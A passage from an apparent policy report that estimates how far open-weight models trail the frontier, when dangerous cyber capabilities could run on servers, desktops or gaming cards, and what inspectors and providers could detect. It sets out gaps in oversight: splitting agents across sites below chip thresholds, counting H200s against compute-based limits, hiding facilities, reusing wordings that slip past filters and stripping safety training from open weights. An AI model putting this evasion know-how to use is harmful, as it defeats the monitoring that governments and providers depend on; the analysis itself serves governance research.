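That range mainly describes GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

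Other measurements from 2026 put the lag at three to eight months. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on Artificial Analysis's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

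Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by about 8 to 10 months where the questions were private and 4 to 6 months where they were public. Their developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, though they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

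All these measurements show how long open models took to reach a level that frontier models had reached earlier, which may differ from how long they will take to reach today's frontier. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

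Extending a trend line is also risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated one index to a lag of zero on 3 December. The company doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, which supports the doubt. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for 2026, with cyber and agent tasks towards the longer end.

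### From a large open model to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on a single gaming card trailed the frontier. It assumed 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, which allowed up to 28 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and about 40 billion on the newer 32 GB card. Epoch fitted one line to the leading small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then measured the average distance between the lines.

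| Test | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes) | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The short context also overstates the size of model the card can run. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch estimates that the KV cache would then take up 15 GiB rather than 6.6 GiB. Under Epoch's formula, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, though newer models with smaller caches would leave more.

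These lags are measured from the closed frontier, so they already include the open-weight lag, and adding another four months would count it twice. Subtracting the three-month open-weight lag that Epoch found for that period leaves roughly three to nine months for the shrinking itself. A direct comparison gives a similar figure. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The first model in Epoch's table to beat that score and fit on a gaming card was LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% and came just under six months after R1.

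Epoch's tables end in August 2025, so 2026 models have to be checked separately. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that Qwen3.5-9B matched Claude Opus 4.1 on GPQA Diamond in early 2026 and ran in 12 GB of memory. He puts the gap at three months, but Epoch dates Opus 4.1 to August 2025, which makes it about seven. Opus 4.1 also did not lead on this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84% in March 2025, so the lag behind the frontier was probably close to a year.

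In PrismML's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. PrismML released its compressed version of the Qwen model in September 2026, so the lag was at most about ten months. Like the previous check, this fits the range of 6 to 12 months.

People who use local models for longer work are less impressed. *Viability of local models for coding*, a programmer's account of trying several on Apple laptops, reports that the models often failed when calling tools, although they usually recovered. Their results were inconsistent and fell far short of those from the big models. For dependable agent work, the lag is probably longer than a year.

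In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a 32 GB gaming card would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind the closed frontier on AISI's short tasks, so the forecast implies a total delay of nearly two years from the closed frontier to a gaming card.

### Converting size into months

A rough formula links the shrinking time to the size of the open model:

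*shrinking time = months per tenfold reduction × log₁₀(parameters of the open model ÷ parameters that fit)*

EXAONE was 21 times smaller than R1 and came 5.8 months later, a rate of 4.4 months per tenfold reduction in size. Osman's forecast of 18 months to shrink GLM-5.2 to 40 billion parameters implies a much slower rate. If GLM-5.2 is the size of GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, that is a 19-fold reduction, or about 14 months per tenfold. The fast rate comes from exam questions and the slow one from a forecast about more general ability, so they are reasonable fastest and slowest cases for a capability that involves both knowledge and long tasks.

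The formula also shows how much a change in model size, compression or memory prices would matter.

| Change | Factor | Effect at the fast rate | Effect at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models grow sevenfold | 7 | 4 months longer | 12 months longer |
| Memory doubles in price | 2 | 1 month longer | 4 months longer |
| Weights shrink from 4.49 to 2.5 bits | 1.8 | 1 month shorter | 4 months shorter |

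### What could lengthen the delay

The sevenfold growth in the table is a real possibility. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack would have about 147 TB of memory, seven times as much as a GB300 rack, and could be in wide use by 2028 or 2029. Developers could then serve models of 30 to 70 trillion parameters about as efficiently as the best current racks serve 10 trillion. They have a reason to build models that large, because adding total parameters barely raises the cost per token if the active parameters stay the same and the model still fits in one rack. At 4 bits, 70 trillion parameters take up 35 TB, enough to fill sixteen B300 servers.

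Open models are growing too. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) calls K3 one of the largest open-weight models ever. K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1 had 18 months earlier. So the time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier can stay the same while the hardware needed to run them becomes more expensive.

Developers can also increase capability by using more inference per task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and an attempt that used them all cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At 85 cents per million, most of these tokens must have been cached input. If the mix was like SemiAnalysis's median agent request, such an attempt amounts to about 700 requests. Four Macs running Muse Spark Open could process those in a little over three hours. They would need two weeks for a task with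 a hundred times as many tokens, so a model that fits on a small machine may still run too slowly for such a task.

Closed developers may limit a strong model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or keep it to themselves. Edwards and Emberson note that their estimate of the lag is then too short, because it includes only models with enough public test results. Leading American developers don't release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The open-weight lag therefore depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, which could also stop publishing weights.

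Those companies face new obstacles. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips have allegedly delayed releases at Zhipu, which makes GLM. Closed developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, and they hide their models' full reasoning, which would make the best training material. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

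It is hard to tell how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, and several deny relying on it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at other work. That would make sense if closed models refuse most dangerous requests, since their answers would then contain few examples to learn from.

Memory prices have risen, so a fixed budget now buys about half as much Mac memory as in 2025, but this affects only the shrinking time. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article, predicted that laptops would stay at 128 GB through 2026 and that almost all improvement in local AI would come from software and models.

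### What could shorten it

Better software alone has greatly improved the AI that a laptop can run. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model for a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in 24 months. The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, which is a doubtful way to treat index points, but the improvement is clearly large. Epoch also found that small models gained 125 points a year in LM Arena's ratings, compared with 80 for frontier models.

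The best open models are already released at about 4 bits per weight, which leaves less room for further compression. Even a method that worked well at 2.5 bits would let a capability leave large facilities only one to four months sooner.

Theft would remove the open-weight lag. A 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, which a gigabit connection could carry in about 11 hours. The thief would still need servers large enough for the whole model, but could then quantize it, or train a smaller model on its exact probabilities without paying for access or getting past the developer's defences. If the thief published the weights, everyone else would have the same options.

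### Three forecasts compared

Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed capability. He expects open models to fall further behind in general ability but to stay fairly close in narrow areas such as coding. Most lags measured in 2026 are about 6 months or less, though the jump to Mythos may take longer to match than earlier ones did.

His argument that few people could afford to run an open model of Mythos's size holds when the weights first appear, although renting three B300 servers would cost about $2,300 a day, a quarter of his estimate. The argument weakens as smaller models catch up. He adds that an attacker also needs a good harness, which smaller hardware does not provide.

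Saagar Pateder forecasts that Mythos's capability will fit in 16 GB of memory by early 2029, about 33 months after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. If open-weight models take eight of those months to catch up, 25 are left for shrinking. By Epoch's formula, 16 GB holds about 12 billion parameters, so a model of K3's size would have to become more than 200 times smaller. That requires a tenfold reduction about every 11 months, which is slower than the reduction in the model size needed for R1's capability but faster than Osman expects. The forecast is plausible for skills such as finding flaws in code, but much less so for matching all of Mythos's knowledge, because a model with 12 billion parameters has too little room for obscure facts.

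In the MIT slides *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson argues that small models will eventually catch up with large ones because extra computation brings diminishing returns. He compares two developers who each start with a budget of $1,000 a year for a model. One keeps the budget fixed, while the other multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year) and better hardware (a factor of 1.4), so effective computation is multiplied each year by 3.9 for the small model and by 14 for the large one. The performance gap first widens and then narrows.

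The next table works through these rates under the assumption that the part of a model's error that training can remove is proportional to computation to the power −0.15. This exponent is only illustrative.

| Year | Small model's remaining error | Large model's remaining error | Gap | Years until the small model reaches the large model's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 67% | 14 points | 0.9 |
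| 3 | 54% | 30% | 24 points | 2.8 |
| 5 | 36% | 14% | 22 points | 4.7 |
| 10 | 13% | 2% | 11 points | 9.4 |

The performance gap peaks after about three and a half years, but the delay in the last column keeps growing. So Thompson could be right that small models converge on large ones in quality, even as each new capability takes longer than the last to reach small models. For an agreement about one dangerous capability, the delay matters more than the average gap.

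His model overestimates the delay in one respect, because it leaves out distillation, which lets a small developer benefit from a large one's spending. It also limits what a developer spends on building an AI model, but does not account for how much memory the finished model needs.

### A dated example

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. In July, K3, an open model, completed it in 1 of 10, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). By that count, an open model came close within about three months. But K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which was the most serious result. The leading models did so for about 20 flaws on average.

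The capability in this example is completing The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 runs. The low case assumes that an open model of K3's size achieves this in December 2026, eight months after Mythos, and that the model size needed then shrinks at the fast rate. The high case assumes a lag of 18 months, which is Lambert's upper limit, an open model with 10 trillion parameters, and the slow rate. Both cases assume today's hardware and prices.

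| Hardware | Largest model that fits | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three rented B300 servers | 2.8 to 10 trillion parameters | December 2026 | October 2027 |
| Four Mac Studios, about $38,000 | about 1.6 trillion | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| Gaming card with 32 GB | about 40 billion | August 2027 | August 2030 |
| Any machine with 16 GB | about 12 billion | October 2027 | March 2031 |

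For servers and desktop clusters, the two cases are less than two years apart, so an agreement signed in 2027 should assume that this capability will soon run outside large facilities. The date for gaming cards is far less certain, but it probably falls in the later half of the range, because skill at long agent tasks is harder to fit into a small model than skill at exams.

The open-weight lag would end when an open model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 runs, and that date would be the starting point for the other rows. The most useful test of the shrinking time would be to run the best models under 40 billion parameters on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. A model that fits on a gaming card should match that average around the end of 2026 at the fast rate, or around the end of 2027 at the slow rate. If one does so by early 2027, the high case for the gaming card moves from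 2030 to the second half of 2028. If none has by the end of 2027, even the slow rate was too high.

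## Judging where a dangerous use can run and what inspectors could see

A gaming card that matches GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones would be of little help to someone who needs a thousand such agents by tonight. Whether a dangerous use can run on given hardware depends on four questions about the use:

1. Does it need the newest model? If only a closed model is good enough, the use can run only where the developer and its cloud partners run that model, unless someone steals the weights. If an open model is good enough, its size determines the minimum hardware.
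2. How many tokens does it take?
3. How soon does the user need them?
4. How many copies of the model have to work at once?

Dividing the number of output tokens by the generation speed gives the time a task takes. At their reported speed of 36 tokens per second, four linked Macs would take about 3.2 days to generate ten million tokens. Multiplying the number of agents by the speed of each gives the total speed the hardware must sustain. Running 1,200 agents at 50 tokens per second each requires 60,000 tokens per second.

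### Token budgets from evaluators

The best public evidence on the second question comes from evaluators, who set a token limit for each attempt at a task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI compared the tokens that agents used on 289 software and cyber tasks with the time a human expert would need. Agents use thousands of tokens on a task that would take an expert a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

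AISI counts total tokens in these budgets, and only about one in 320 is output in SemiAnalysis's median agent request. The table therefore uses the earlier estimate of about 17 seconds per request for four Macs running Muse Spark Open. Dividing a budget of 100 million tokens by 36 tokens per second would give a wait of 32 days, but that wrongly treats every token as output.

| Total tokens | Requests | Time on four Macs |
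|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 | 2 minutes |
| 100 million | 700 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 billion | 7,000 | 33 hours |
| 10 billion | 70,000 | 14 days |

By the same conversion, ten million output tokens correspond to about 3.2 billion total tokens and take 4.4 days, up from 3.2 days for writing alone, once prefill and pauses are included. These figures are rough. Long contexts slow the Macs down, and an open model may need more tokens than the models AISI tested, or may fail no matter how many it uses.

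### Expert advice to one person

Suppose someone asks 200 difficult questions and the model generates 5,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning, for a total of a million output tokens. Four Macs could generate these in under eight hours. A single B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 187 tokens per second would take about an hour and a half and cost around $50 to rent. The user needs only one copy and can probably wait, so the last three questions hardly restrict this use.

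The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard token budget. According to AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and do little when feedback is missing or late. Someone who asks for advice in an unfamiliar field often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so asking a weak model ten times is a poor substitute for asking a strong one once. HealthBench is only a rough guide to advice on other subjects, but the same reasoning should apply.

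The main question is therefore whether any open model contains enough knowledge to give the advice. If the advice depends on obscure facts, models with many total parameters have an advantage, and these need a server or a few linked desktops. If it depends on common textbook knowledge and careful reasoning, a gaming card may be enough. Evaluators can test this by giving models of different sizes the same questions and having experts grade the answers.

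### One long cyber task

A long cyber task is different because the agent can usually tell whether a step worked, so more tokens do help. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

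The Last Ones takes more tokens, and no model that AISI tested has completed it with fewer than 30 million. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

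A patient user can therefore get more capability from slow hardware by waiting longer, but each further gain doubles the wait. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On four Macs with 512 GB each, K3 would write roughly 10 tokens per second, so an attempt that used 100 million tokens would last about ten hours, and ten attempts about four days. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%, so the expected wait for a success could be anything from a day to more than a month.

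Whether the user has that long depends on the target. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of cyber agents, stops each task after two hours and allows up to 500 steps for the longest ones, which leaves about 14 seconds per step. At 17 seconds per step, the four Macs running Muse Spark Open would need 2.4 hours for all 500, slightly over the limit. The test sets that limit for convenience, but a real defender can also cut an attack short by noticing the intruder or fixing the flaw. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Against a well-defended network, fast hardware would probably matter more than one would expect from the budgets.

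So one long task needs the newest model only for the first months after a capability appears. After that, it needs a server or a desktop cluster and takes between a few hours and a few weeks.

### A large population of agents

The hardware needed to run 1,200 agents at 50 tokens per second each depends mainly on the number of copies. Together they would generate 60,000 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis's test of V4 Pro with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a GB300 rack served 1,113 requests at 71 tokens per second each, or about 79,000 tokens per second in total. One rack is therefore enough, with about a quarter of its capacity to spare. Long contexts would use some of that margin, but agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, so fewer than 1,200 would be generating tokens at any moment.

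Desktops are a poor way to reach this total. A cluster of four Macs produces about 155 tokens per second if handling 16 requests at once raises its output by a factor of 4.3. Matching the rack's 60,000 would take almost 390 clusters, which would cost nearly $15 million, and each agent would get only about 10 tokens per second. A GB200 rack costs about $3.3 million to buy, while renting 72 chips at $4 an hour each costs about $6,900 a day.

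If the agents can be slow, running at 10 tokens per second each, only 75 clusters could run all 1,200 of them. That is 300 Macs, costing about $2.9 million. Scher and Thiergart thought that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool many consumer machines. That seems right for tens of thousands of gaming cards spread over many homes, but less certain for 300 desktop computers in one office.

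Much larger populations of agents do need a large facility. A million agents running at 50 tokens per second each would take about 630 racks, which together draw 95 megawatts.

### One rack in H100-equivalents

Proposals for international agreements usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents or in operations per second. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about one quadrillion (10¹⁵) 16-bit operations per second and a GB300 rack about 180 quadrillion, so a rack is about 180 H100-equivalents. The figure is about 150 by power, because the rack draws about 150 kilowatts and a facility with H100s needs about one kilowatt per chip. It is about 260 by memory, which may be the fairest measure for large models.

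Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several draft agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, described at the start, has the strictest threshold and requires monitoring above 16 H100s. A proposal by Miotti and colleagues requires a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and one by Aguirre requires a licence above 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. The table compares these thresholds with the hardware in the three cases.

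| Installation | H100-equivalents | Proposals that would regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Four Mac Studios | Not normally counted as AI chips | None |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | None |
| Server with eight B300s | 20 | Scher and colleagues |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 180 | Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues |
| 55 GB300 racks | 10,000 | All three |

Even the strictest threshold has a gap, because H100-equivalents measure computing speed, but the minimum hardware needed to run a model depends on memory. An H200 computes no faster than an H100 but has more memory. A user ran Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s, which count as 16 H100-equivalents and so stay within the draft treaty's limit. A limit on total memory would close this gap if it covered every kind of chip that can run the model.

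### What an inspector can see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. Facilities of that size have large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on buildings with similar dimensions. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled units are more common and look much like those on other buildings. At 100 H100-equivalents, a facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

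The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 55 times the size of one rack and 500 times the size of a B300 server. An inspector who relied on satellites could therefore miss nearly 90,000 agents, the number that 55 racks could run with each agent generating 50 tokens per second. Electricity records don't help much either, because between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of about that size.

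The figure of 10,000 could be too high or too low. It rests on a single analysis of public information, which Koopmanschap and Barten say does not establish the smallest facility that anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But the figure also assumes that the owner does not try to hide the facility. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

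Inspectors could learn little from network traffic. Agents whose requests match SemiAnalysis's median read about 3.6 new tokens for each one they write, so 1,200 of them exchange about 276,000 tokens per second with the outside world. At four bytes per token, that is about nine megabits per second, which many home connections can carry. Because this use needs so little bandwidth, one of the measures that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising would not stop it. They propose slow links between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical but are designed to let text in and out. Such links would hinder a large model only if each group of chips were too small to hold it.

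Scher and Thiergart think a state that already has the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, so they prefer to track chips rather than look for buildings. The supply chain is easier to watch because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips from the factory works at any threshold, since the inspector follows each chip individually.

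Investigators would have difficulty accounting for all the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million chips, enough to fill nearly 14,000 racks, would remain unaccounted for.

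Smuggling adds to the number. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for more than 600 eight-chip servers.

### What an inspector can see from inside

Inspectors can gather more evidence when they have access to known data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could provide evidence on its own. One uses security features built into the chips, another uses added network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and a third uses added analog sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

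They designed this system for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They write that small deployments could go undetected within the analog sensors' margins of error. A 20-megawatt data centre might hold 130 racks, so one rack draws about 0.75% of its power. If inspectors can estimate the declared work's power use only to within 1%, they can't tell whether one rack is running something else. The layers that rely on people also become weaker, because a small deployment needs few staff and so has fewer potential whistleblowers.

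On-chip features and network taps might still work at this scale, by confirming that every copy of a model's weights is encrypted and that only approved chips can decrypt it. But Baker and colleagues note that these technologies have unsolved technical and security problems. This check also can't cover open-weight models, because it requires that the weights have never left approved chips.

Scher and Thiergart thought limits on inference might be feasible for hardware with more than 64 cutting-edge chips, but likely infeasible for consumer hardware. Most of the hardware in the three cases falls between those two levels. Kimi K3 needs eight B300s, and even a closed model with 30 trillion parameters would need only 56 at 4 bits per weight. The population of 1,200 agents needs about 72 chips, but its owner could keep each site below the 64-chip threshold by splitting the agents between two sites.

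### What providers can already do

If the dangerous use runs on a commercial provider's service, inspectors don't have to find anything, because the provider already sees every request. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the records are true and seven enforce limits. He compared them with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026.

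Fifteen of the twenty have what he calls a commercial technical substrate, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a product. They include counting tokens per request, identifying account holders, filtering outputs, limiting request rates and cutting off a customer. The other five include cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced a given output, which are too slow for large models, and measuring the energy used by each request.

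An existing technology may not stop a determined opponent, so Ansari rated each mechanism against opponents with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the twenty he rated adequate against two of these roles.

| Opponent | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of someone else's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer who runs the service | 9 | 2 | 0 |

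None of the safeguards is adequate against a state-level deployer, because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, away from the provider's filters and records. Three offer partial protection: hardware-based proof that a particular model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and differed by one point on each of the other two. More importantly, Ansari rated commercial services and treated local use as a gap in their coverage. A person who downloads a model to four Macs has few resources but is also the deployer, so none of the providers' controls apply. For such cases, Ansari falls back on controls over the hardware.

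Rented servers are a middle case. The hosting company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but if the customer installs an open model, the company may never see the prompts. It would probably notice a customer who rents 72 chips for a month, but probably not one who rents eight for a weekend, because thousands of other customers look the same.

When a provider does see the requests, even a weak filter can work well against long tasks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a classifier, a small program that flags forbidden requests, could miss most of them and still be useful, because a serious violation takes many requests and inspectors need to catch only one. Suppose the classifier catches 1% of forbidden requests and each one independently has the same chance. Over 700 requests, the chance of catching at least one is

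*1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%*

The chance of detecting a user is 87% over 200 questions but only 10% over ten. These figures are optimistic, because a user who finds a wording that gets past the filter will use it again. False alarms also limit the method. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, someone has to review 100,000 innocent requests daily.

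### Does controlling the large providers still work?

People who accept these figures can still disagree about policy. One view is that controlling the large providers covers what matters most, the newest models and mass use. Open models trail by roughly four to eight months, and during that time the most dangerous capabilities run only on the developers' and their partners' machines. Scher and Thiergart note that those with the most computing power may keep the most capable systems even as everyone's efficiency improves. Watching those few may be enough for a rule that concerns the highest capability at any given time.

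Large providers also give defenders an advantage. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system now means using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. A defender with one rack can generate about 500 times as many tokens per second as an attacker with four Macs, even if the Macs handle sixteen requests at once. The defender may also have a newer model.

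The counterargument is that many dangerous uses need neither the newest model nor mass use. One person seeking advice needs only one copy of a good enough model, which may be a year old. Even 1,200 agents fit in one rack. Defenders' greater resources help only where someone spends them, and a small hospital or water company may spend nothing. The first view also depends on developers keeping their weights secret. Scher and Thiergart think secrecy may be the only chance to monitor inference, but building protection against the most capable states could take many years.

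The other view is that controlling providers restricts each capability only until an open model has it, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safety training, which takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes, according to AISI findings cited by Gomes. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may make matters worse, because people move to foreign providers, smuggled chips or local software that no one monitors. In the previous section's example, a model able to complete The Last Ones could run on rented servers by October 2027 even in the slow case.

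A defender of provider controls can answer that the delay is useful. If the owners of important software use the newest model to find and fix flaws in their code, an equally capable open model will find fewer of them eight months later. The delay helps most against cyberattacks on systems that someone maintains. It helps less against dangerous advice, because a fact that helps someone cause harm usually remains true, and defences such as new vaccines can take longer than eight months to prepare.

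The delay could also give governments time to put controls in the chips. Gomes favours chips that can prove what they are running, so that open models could circulate while inspectors monitor the hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that restrictions covering nearly all AI chips would take two to six years to develop, many times the current lag of open models. The controls would also have to cover the millions of chips already in use. If they also had to cover consumer machines, governments would be monitoring people's own computers, which Scher and Thiergart warn could infringe on privacy rights.
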